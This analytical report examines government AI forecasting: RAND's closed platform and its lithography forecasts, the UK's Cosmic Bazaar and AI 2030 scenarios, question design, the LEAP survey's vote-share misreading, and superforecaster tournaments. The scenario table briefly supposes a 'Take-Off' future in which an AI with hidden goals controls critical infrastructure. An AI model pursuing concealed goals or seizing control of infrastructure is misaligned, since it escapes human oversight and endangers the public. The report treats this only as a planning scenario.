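The 45% EUV forecast looks too high. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China might reach commercial production of 5-nanometre chips with domestic EUV machines, and arrives at dates from 2037 to 2044. That milestone is harder than the one RAND asked about. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before a customer used the technology to make 5-nanometre chips commercially. Subtracting those three years gives roughly 2034 to 2041, still well after RAND's deadline. China could move faster by copying ASML's solutions,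 recruiting its engineers or using AI in the research, but a 45% forecast would require a lot of confidence in those shortcuts.

The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no. According to the AI Futures Project, a Chinese chipmaker was still testing domestic DUV machines in September 2025, and their maker was aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, a study based on this work, compares crowd forecasting with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026) lists the study under 7 May 2026 and reports that the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so this finding presumably rests on a single outcome.

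The study came out 17 months after forecasting closed and four months after the DUV deadline. It could still inform decisions about EUV, but the DUV forecast was no longer useful as a forecast. Dang had planned to propose policies, while RAND's description of the study mainly covers how well the two methods work. Officials may have seen the numbers earlier in private reports, but there is no public evidence that anyone deciding on export controls used them.

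### The closure and what should replace it

RAND did not give a date or reason in its closing notice. The platform closed after 16 April 2026, when staff resolved the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026). Only 27 people had answered it, making 61 forecasts in total.

Even inside RAND, it is unclear how much analysts used the forecasts. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a tournament for RAND staff, reported not having used the platform's forecasts directly, but found the habit of breaking questions into parts useful for designing research. Lennart Heim, who studied AI computing at RAND and began forecasting on Foretell, gives a more favourable account in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. While forecasting, Heim saw signs that computing power was becoming more important before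 Nvidia's share price reflected it. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that some of the platform's value lay in training analysts, which a count of forecasts delivered would not measure.

A successor needs a sponsor willing to pay after the start-up grant runs out. It also needs an official for each question who can say what decision the forecast will inform and when that decision will be made. Had staff known both, they could have delivered the lithography forecasts in December 2024 and left the study of methods for later. The platform also needs someone to keep long-range forecasts until they can be scored. RAND's archive covers the 298 scored questions, so it apparently omits the EUV forecast, which is due to be checked in 2030.

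Several proposals would put the next platform under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania institute, recommended building it there, with a classified site and an unclassified one that allies might join. INFER had also hoped to add classified sites, years after the agencies first tried a classified prediction market. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reported that the National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, was about to pilot crowd forecasting again.

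That pilot evidently did not become permanent, because two years later others were asking ODNI to resume the work. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), attributes much of the failure to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis to internal politics. It also argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that mattered to policy. It recommends having officials from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions, putting the forecasts into briefings those officials already receive, and reviewing afterwards whether the forecasts affected any decision.

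A standing platform would supplement ordinary analysis rather than replace it. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), also presents forecasting as an addition to the agencies' existing methods. This supplementary role may make forecasting easier for analysts to accept, but it also makes the platform easier to cut.

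Turan and colleagues suggested that either the RAND Forecasting Initiative or a national security centre run by the research organisation MITRE could host a pilot. There is no public sign that ODNI took up the proposal, and RAND's platform has since closed.

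## Forecasts and scenarios inside the UK government

The British government ran its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, which has also closed. The government's fullest published work on the future of AI is a set of scenarios, which describe possible futures that officials can test plans against. The Government Office for Science led the work and decided not to estimate how likely the scenarios are.

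### Cosmic Bazaar

Cosmic Bazaar belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who is responsible for the standard of British intelligence analysis. The PHIA and their team are part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that go to the Joint Intelligence Committee. Senior officials on the committee agree on what to tell ministers.

The platform opened in April 2020 on software from Cultivate Labs, which also built INFER's website. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. The average was about eight each, though some 200 people took part regularly. The platform had 30 to 40 questions open at a time, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given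 date or how far Covid-19 infections would fall.

Forecasters could use only public information, so the site was unclassified and officials could log in from home or from a posting abroad, unlike users of the classified American market. Forecasters were anonymous, so a junior data scientist could argue with an ambassador about the evidence. The site ranked people by accuracy, and the only rewards were virtual badges and branded notebooks. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so were "incredibly accurate". Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the results are not public, so outsiders can't check his claim.

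The government hoped to find forecasters it could call on in a crisis, and to notice dangers that analysts were missing while Covid took up their time. In October 2020 forecasters on the platform were asked about Mozambique, and their answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was higher than officials had thought. Others in government then looked more closely, and the forecasters turned out to be right. The Economist also found that the platform's forecasts were beginning to reach policy teams working on Covid and counter-terrorism. The forecasts did affect what some officials paid attention to, but there is no public record of a decision that they changed.

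An analyst using one of the platform's percentages in a formal assessment would normally have had to turn it into words. According to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, British analysts write "unlikely" or "probable" because a figure like 55% would look more precise than most intelligence judgements are. Each term has a range on a standard scale, the probability yardstick. For example, "likely" means 55–75% and "remote chance" means 0–5%.

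In the middle of the scale, this conversion loses little accuracy. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% will be within 10 points of the crowd's forecast, which adds at most 0.01 to the expected Brier score if the crowd is right. The loss is more serious at the bottom, because a 0.1% risk and a 5% risk get the same words although the second is fifty times greater. Some of the AI risks that most worry governments may lie in that range.

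Cosmic Bazaar's only publicly known set of AI questions came from a collaboration with INFER. INFER (2023) announced in February that both sites would post identical questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by then. The collaboration could have been a valuable experiment because, unlike the volunteers and intelligence analysts in Goldstein's study, both groups gave their forecasts in polls on software from the same company. The main difference was that one site's forecasters were officials and the other's were mostly members of the public.

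But the exercise included few questions. On INFER's page for the topic, which closed in January 2024, none of the 20 leading forecasters had answered more than six questions across all three subjects. INFER reported gaining "comparative insight" from the exercise but gave no figures.

The journalist Sasha Ingber, in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, reports that Cosmic Bazaar has ended. Its forecasting work may restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. An independent institute could publish its results and recruit AI researchers from outside government, neither of which Cosmic Bazaar did. But it would be further from the people who use the forecasts, and the Mozambique answers had an effect because colleagues inside government saw them and could follow them up.

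### The AI 2030 scenarios

Questions on Cosmic Bazaar had to have a clear answer by a fixed date. Policymakers often want to know something vaguer, such as whether China will become more aggressive. Philip Tetlock calls this conflict the "rigour-relevance trade-off". Scenarios can cover the economy, security and daily life in one story, but they lack this rigour because nobody can score them afterwards.

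The Government Office for Science helps departments plan for the future. Its ambition is for all civil servants to consider future change routinely, according to its *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*. It developed its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, when the research was about 18 months old. The office replaced the scenarios in June 2026, working with the AI Security Institute and DSIT.

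According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team built the original set of scenarios starting from five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. These were how capable AI is, who can own and access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

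Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as narratives.

The comparisons can strongly influence the result. If the team decides, for example, that very advanced AI and close international cooperation cannot occur together, it removes all eight combinations containing that pair. As few as four such judgements could cut the list from 32 to 13, so anyone relying on the scenarios should want to know which judgements the team made.

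For the 2026 set, the office kept the same general method and rewrote the evidence. It made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. Six axes would give 64 combinations, but the office describes a revision of the earlier scenarios and no second round of elimination. Officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in the workshops. The five new scenarios are:

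| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Other developments | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows. AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic gain, limited job losses, security measures contain most harms | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread | AI "Wild West" |
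| Augmented Growth | Progress continues. AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, many new jobs, shared safety standards among allies | None |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces many workers, and profits flow overseas | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and a leading system with hidden goals controls critical infrastructure | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI |

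The 2023 team avoided any largely favourable future because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. The new set includes Augmented Growth for balance. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, but the scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn gets 3 for distribution and access in its narrative and 2 in an annex.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the report's scope. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

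These scenarios would also be awkward to forecast. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any response from the British government so that departments can test their own policies, though the office said in 2023 that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

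Each narrative also contains many separate developments. If a scenario had five main elements, each independent and with a 60% chance, all five would come true only 8% of the time. That figure would be little help in judging whether the general direction was right, and a minister who saw it might ignore Take-Off altogether.

But a department with a limited budget has to weight the scenarios, even if it never writes the weights down. Suppose a retraining programme costs £100 million and saves £300 million only if AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. The programme is worth funding if the chance of that is above one in three, so a minister who approves or rejects it purely on these grounds is implicitly judging whether the chance is that high.

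Officials might instead note that the programme is worthwhile in three of the five scenarios. If they count that in its favour, they are in effect giving it a 60% chance of being worthwhile, based on scenarios that experts chose for their variety. Planners can do without probabilities only when the same option is best in every scenario, or when they would lose little by waiting to see which scenario occurs.

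The office also makes judgements about likelihood throughout its own report. In its guidance, it tells officials to ask whether a proposal makes certain scenarios more likely, and to prepare for "low probability, high impact events". In its key findings, it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete at the top. According to an annex, Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints partly because AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Cutting the 32 combinations to 13 by removing the implausible ones also required a crude judgement about probability. In 2023 the office also commissioned research on how plausible members of the public found each scenario.

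The office's argument is therefore a good reason not to put a percentage on each of the five narratives, but a weak reason to give no probabilities at all. The office could ask a panel how likely each of the three levels of AI progress is, assuming British policy stays the same. The levels overlap much less than the narratives do, and the office already describes them separately in an annex. "Most cognitive tasks" would need a stricter definition first. If percentages looked too precise, the office could publish ranges from the probability yardstick.

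There are precedents for combining forecasts with scenarios. RAND and Metaculus have a method for doing so, and DSIT has paid Good Judgment's British partner to quantify supply chain scenarios, though the numbers may not have been probabilities.

### The forecasts behind the scenarios

The Government Office for Science's doubts about quantitative forecasting go back to *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper it published before the 2023 summit. The paper calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because forecasts depend on assumptions, often draw on too narrow a pool of expertise, and frequently overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They may also leave out regulation, organisational culture and public acceptance.

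The AI forecasts that the paper cites are mostly models by individual authors. One extrapolates the performance of language models, another estimates how fast AI will advance as computing power grows, and a third puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. The objection that forecasts leave out regulation is fair for a trend line but weaker for a panel, whose members can take a likely new law into account, although a panel made up only of engineers might still misjudge it. The paper also notes that forecasts are stronger when combined with qualitative insight, which is a reason to use them alongside scenarios.

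The paper mentions forecasting platforms once. It reports that surveys of experts from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and that some public surveys and prediction platforms gave much earlier dates for AGI. It cites a Metaculus question for the platforms but doesn't give the date users predicted. The question was about the first "weakly general" AI system, while the paper defines AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. That difference may explain some of the gap between the platform and the expert surveys.

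The paper's verbal probabilities can also mislead. It reprints the probability yardstick, on which "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. It also reports that many experts consider an existential threat from AI, defined as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, "highly unlikely". A reader who applied the yardstick would conclude that many experts put the chance at 10–20%, which is probably not what they meant. The paper could have used "remote chance", the yardstick's term for anything up to 5%.

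The 2026 report cites many sources, but not Metaculus, Good Judgment or the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Its annex on critical uncertainties instead relies heavily on trend data, much of it from the research group Epoch AI and from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

One of these trends shows how a panel could have helped. METR estimates the length of software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling roughly every three months. Its annex gives a doubling time of about seven months across many domains.

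If models improved at the slower rate on software tasks from February 2026, they would first complete tasks that take a person a month in spring 2028. At the faster rate, they would do so in early 2027. The office's description of 2030 if progress merely continues includes models completing month-long tasks. The office rightly warns that results on software tasks don't carry over directly to other work, so these dates are not forecasts of Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy. But the two dates are more than a year apart, and an official planning for 2030 would benefit from experts' probabilities for how long the faster trend will last.

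### Other routes into Whitehall

DSIT has supported at least one expert panel on AI. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which the research company Ipsos asked experts how adopting AI will affect the skills workers need. The research ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the government published the report in January 2026. A panel on AI capabilities would need a much faster schedule, or its first answers would be more than two years old when published.

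The AI Security Institute (AISI) would be a suitable place to produce such forecasts. AISI's job advert for the head of its Insights group describes teams for situational awareness, risk analysis and assessment. The group also maintains an AI Risk Matrix for use across government, which the institute wants to make a "cornerstone product" for AI policy. Risk matrices usually rate each harm by likelihood and severity, so this one may contain the kind of estimate that the scenarios omit.

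Another advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offers the chance to lead work on AI capability trends and forecasts and to present findings to people who brief senior decision-makers. The adverts are evidence of what the institute wants to do, but they don't show that it has made forecasts with probabilities that anyone could later score.

Outside forecasters can also work with departments directly. The Swift Centre has worked with the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and DSIT, but there is no public account of the questions it answered or what officials did with the results. Good Judgment can reach government buyers through the Futures Procurement Network, which should make a purchase easier but isn't evidence that a department has bought forecasts about AI.

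### Who has used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies and that there is regular demand for them. It doesn't list the policies or say how any of them changed. People from many departments helped write the scenarios in workshops, which shows interest but doesn't show that their departments used the scenarios to make decisions.

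The report's one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to look for weaknesses in its current strategies. It kept three: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Staff extended each one further into the future and asked what it would mean for patients, the workforce, and the health and care systems. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios in response. The report does not mention any strategy or budget that changed as a result.

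The example also shows how a department can weight scenarios without numbers. The health department assumed highly capable AI as a baseline because it thought the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It therefore left out both scenarios in which progress slows. That may have been sensible, and the department stated its choice openly, so others can challenge it. But the remaining scenarios could not test how a hospital programme that depends on very capable AI would cope if the technology fell short. A panel's estimate of the chance of a slowdown would have helped the department judge whether it could safely skip that test.

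## Writing questions about AI

A panel can't estimate the chance of an event until someone writes a question with a definite answer. An employment minister might ask, "Will AI replace most office work this decade?" Two forecasters who roughly understood the minister could both answer 30% and still be predicting quite different events.

### From one question to six

The easiest word to fix is "decade". The decade could end on 31 December 2029 or 31 December 2030, and the department only has to choose one. Even with the later date, a change in March 2031 counts the same as one that never happens.

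"Office work" is harder to define. Statisticians count people by occupation, and the nearest British category is administrative and secretarial jobs. Using that category gives the question a dependable source but leaves out the accountants, lawyers and programmers the minister may have had in mind. The department could draw up a wider list of desk jobs, but then forecasters would have to guess how officials will treat borderline cases.

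"Replace" combines three claims: AI can do the work at a reasonable cost, employers use it, and they employ fewer people as a result. Each can be true without the next. With a separate question for each claim, the minister would no longer get a single answer but could see where the process is likely to stall. That matters because a country whose firms are slow to adopt AI needs different policies from one where AI can't yet do the job.

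If a department asks whether most clerical jobs will disappear within four years, "most" suggests a fall of at least half, which hardly any forecaster would expect. A threshold of 20% would reveal more disagreement among forecasters, though that isn't "most". The department could also ask for a probability at each of several thresholds.

The result might look like this:

| Question | How it is settled | What it leaves out |
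|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will an AI system complete 80% of a fixed set of 200 clerical tasks as well as a trained official? | A test the department commissions now and repeats each year | Work that doesn't divide into tasks, such as calming an angry caller |
| Will it cost less per task than the official's pay? | The same test | The cost of checking the AI's work |
| By the end of 2029, will half of firms with ten or more staff use AI for clerical work? | A question added to an official business survey | How much each firm uses it |
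| Will the number of administrative and secretarial jobs fall by 20% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030? | Official employment figures | Other office jobs, and the cause of the fall |
| If so, will most of a named panel of economists blame AI for at least half of the fall? | A vote in 2031 | Anything the economists get wrong |
| How many of these jobs will there be at the end of 2027? | Official employment figures | Everything after 2027 |

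The last question is included because it resolves soon, which gives the minister an early warning and some evidence of how well the panel forecasts. Before sending out any of the six questions, the department could ask two colleagues to work out separately how each would have resolved in a past year. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

The minister may want to multiply the answers to answer the original question. That works only if each question assumes that the previous events have happened, and even then the result can be misleading. In Good Judgment's review of the Carlsmith report, superforecasters judged six steps to an existential catastrophe by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. The group's median answers in May 2023 multiply to 0.2%, but its median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of the gap arises because a product of medians need not equal the median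 of everyone's products. But individuals were inconsistent too. In the first round, one reviewer's six answers multiplied to 0.4%, while the same reviewer put the overall risk at 15%. A department that asks about the steps should also ask for the total, and have forecasters explain any large difference.

### How definitions drive AGI dates

In the same project's AGI forecasts, Good Judgment counted AGI as existing once a program could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The median forecasts in May 2023 were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median forecast was a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

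Good Judgment's published table gives individual answers for the first step of Carlsmith's argument, though not for AGI. The first step is that, by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that can make plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research. In September 2022, 21 reviewers working alone put the probability between 5% and 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. By May 2023, after other superforecasters had joined and the group had debated the questions, the median was 80%.

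In one exercise, the group gave an 80% probability to Carlsmith's kind of AI and 40% to AGI by the same deadline. Carlsmith's definition requires superhuman ability at only some tasks, and such systems need only be feasible, whereas Good Judgment's definition of AGI covers every job, at a fixed price. An official who read only one of these forecasts could come away with a probability half or twice the other.

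Metaculus's best-known AGI question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), uses a set of tests. The prediction market site Manifold copied an earlier version in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which requires a single, unified system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert-style questioning by the judges is designed to expose it
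- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average 90% on a question-and-answer test covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

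80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car test could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote work. But the tests don't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a third definition in its spring 2026 LEAP survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results, which differ from the other two in almost every respect:

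| | Good Judgment, May 2023 | Metaculus, mid-2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Any human job | Pass four tests | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Included, read literally | A model car | Excluded |
| Cost limit | $25 an hour | None | Five times the cost of human labour |
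| Forecast | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 | Median of November 2030 | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

A straight line between Good Judgment's probabilities for 2070 and 2100 reaches 50% in 2085, while Metaculus's median is 2030. It would be wrong to report this as a 55-year disagreement, because the two groups used different definitions and answered about three years apart, in a period when forecasts were moving quickly. Metaculus's median was still October 2033 in October 2025. The groups also attract different people, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus draws those who are unusually interested in AI. Nobody can work out how much of the gap comes from each cause without asking the same people about both definitions at the same time.

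LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Given the 80% chance that it does, the experts' forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The institute's article also describes its definition of AGI in two ways. The main text compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "top human performance", a higher bar.

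None of these dates answers the minister's question. LEAP's definition comes closest because it concerns desk work, but firms could cut many clerical jobs long before AI beats strong professionals in every such occupation. Even a poor definition is better than none, though. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so the prediction can't be scored.

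### Scoring forecasts against other people's judgement

Some questions will never have an official source to settle them. In 2031, for example, economists may still disagree about why clerical jobs disappeared. Other questions, such as those about 2070, can't be scored soon enough to reward careful forecasting. Intersubjective resolution addresses both problems by scoring forecasters against other people's judgement.

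*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and well informed should do best by trying to work out the true answer, because the other group will be doing the same.

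Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can earn the reward without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize if their answers match. All three could write zero, and none would gain by changing it. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, they have to do it too in order to match the third's answer. The method therefore depends on choosing forecasters with good records. Large groups also help, because they give people less reason to ignore evidence that others might miss. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

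Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to predict other forecasters' answers, to predict outcomes that could be checked, or to forecast with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the first group had to match the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, so the experiment did not fully test two groups predicting each other.

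Shared bias is a bigger problem in AI forecasting. If everyone on both teams underestimates progress, they will score well and win prizes for agreeing, even though their forecasts are wrong. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock sensibly propose using scores for agreement to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. A panel on AGI should also answer some questions that close within a year, so that its accuracy can be scored.

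### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

LEAP's first survey used a different version, in which the panel will later vote on what happened. The survey described three scenarios, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. For rapid progress, the average expert's answer was 23%. The first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

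Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference in November 2025. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard compares it to an election forecast, where a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. One of the report's authors first defended the use of probabilities, citing research on intersubjective resolution. The blogger titotal then raised the argument with the institute. By 2 December the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

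The two readings can lead to very different answers. Suppose an expert expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to do so if it isn't. LEAP scores the question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, that average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. A similar example in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives the same figure. If the same expert instead answered 23%, they would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%. Another expert, who also expected 85% but was sure that nobody would vote "rapid" by mistake, could answer 23% while believing the chance was 27%.

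Correcting the report couldn't fix the answers, because nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted he had misread the question. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

The institute worded the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, which could make a direct question impossible to score. Ezra Karger also told titotal that the wording separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what that person expects the other experts to say, and that the error had no large effect on the report's findings. titotal accepts the case for scoring but recommends asking for the plain probability first, then asking about the panel's verdict. Asking both adds almost no work, and a government commissioning a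 panel should insist on it.

Bouchard originally objected that even the "slow" progress scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected AI to stall had no closer option. The author who replied said that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points may be right, but an official who reads that experts expect "slow progress" won't picture AI this capable.

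LEAP's later AGI question is clearer because its answer is a probability. Forecasters estimate how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so their answers still depend partly on how they expect the panel to judge.

### Benchmark questions

Questions about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with published scores, avoid most disputes about the outcome. Forecasters can also extrapolate from past scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

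Benchmarks can stop being informative long before the deadline. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks back at forecasts made for LEAP in August 2025, when Todd, a member of the panel, predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, so a government can learn very little from the score about progress over the rest of the decade. Even a perfect forecast would have been little help with the minister's question, since Todd sees no large effect on employment so far.

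Questions with short deadlines can also become outdated. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

It helps to ask when AI will reach a given score, and to name in advance a harder test that will replace the first once it is nearly solved. The question also needs a rule for what happens if its source disappears. Epoch AI reports that one survey question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but the question ended without an answer because OpenAI dropped the category. If a government's question relies on a company's ratings, the company can end the question by dropping them. The government can avoid this problem by paying for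 its own test, as in the first row of the minister's table.

### Precise answers to questions nobody asked

A minister who asks about office work may receive a probability about secretaries. Critics of forecasting can fairly object that this is very common. Karger and colleagues, who work in the field, concede that tournament results are often of doubtful relevance to policymakers weighing complex trade-offs with limited resources. They add that researchers agree much less on how to measure the quality of a question than the accuracy of an answer. Incentives make the problem worse. Forecasters build their reputations on scores, which require questions with clear outcomes, and nobody scores them on choosing useful questions.

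A commissioner can avoid much of this by interviewing the decision-maker before anyone writes a question. Half an hour may be enough to find out what the minister has to decide and by when, what the minister would do today, and what news would change that choice. If the decision is whether next year's budget should pay for retraining, the department needs a forecast of how many clerical workers will be looking for new jobs by 2029, and in which towns, rather than a forecast about "most office work".

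The commissioner should then write down which answer would change the plan. The retraining programme described earlier would cost £100 million and save £300 million if AI advances far enough, so it is worth funding only if the chance of that is above one in three. Suppose the minister puts the chance at 50% and intends to go ahead. If no plausible forecast would fall below one in three, the department doesn't need to pay for one. But if the minister thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the panel will forecast 20%, and that it will otherwise forecast 60%, the forecast could be worth buying. At 20%, the programme would lose £40 million on average, which cancelling it would save. A one-in-four chance of saving £40 million is worth £10 million, about 150 times what DSIT paid for its 2024 forecasting contract. This assumes that the panel is well calibrated and that the minister would really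 cancel the programme.

Some officials won't be able to name a threshold, and some won't know which risks to ask about. In those cases, the panel should first suggest events worth forecasting and explain how each would affect the department, before estimating any probabilities. If the decision depends on a policy's effects, the questions also have to be conditional on the policy being adopted.

Once the wording is final, the official should read each question and say what they would conclude from a yes and from a no. If the official takes a 23% vote share to mean a 23% chance, the commissioner can still rewrite the question.

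## Surveying experts and superforecasters

A government can put its questions about AI to AI specialists or to superforecasters. The specialists understand the technology, but few have a record of scored predictions. Superforecasters have such a record, though mostly on geopolitics, and most aren't AI specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters the same questions. When the two groups disagree, an official can read the written reasons from both and judge whether one group knows something that the other has missed.

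Some of these studies are very small. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot in which 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. A group of 18 can help researchers identify what forecasters disagree about, but replacing one or two participants could noticeably change the median forecast.

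### The 2022 tournament

The institute's founders first tried the pairing on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Rose Hadshar's account, written with the institute, describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next mixed the two groups, and finally gave each team a summary of another team's arguments.

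The organisers rewarded persuasive written arguments as well as accuracy. In a contest that rewards only accuracy, someone with a good argument can gain by hiding it from rivals. Rewarding persuasion gave the experts a reason to share what they knew and the superforecasters a reason to explain their doubts.

The two groups still ended far apart on AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Few participants, even those who argued most, changed their minds much during the four months.

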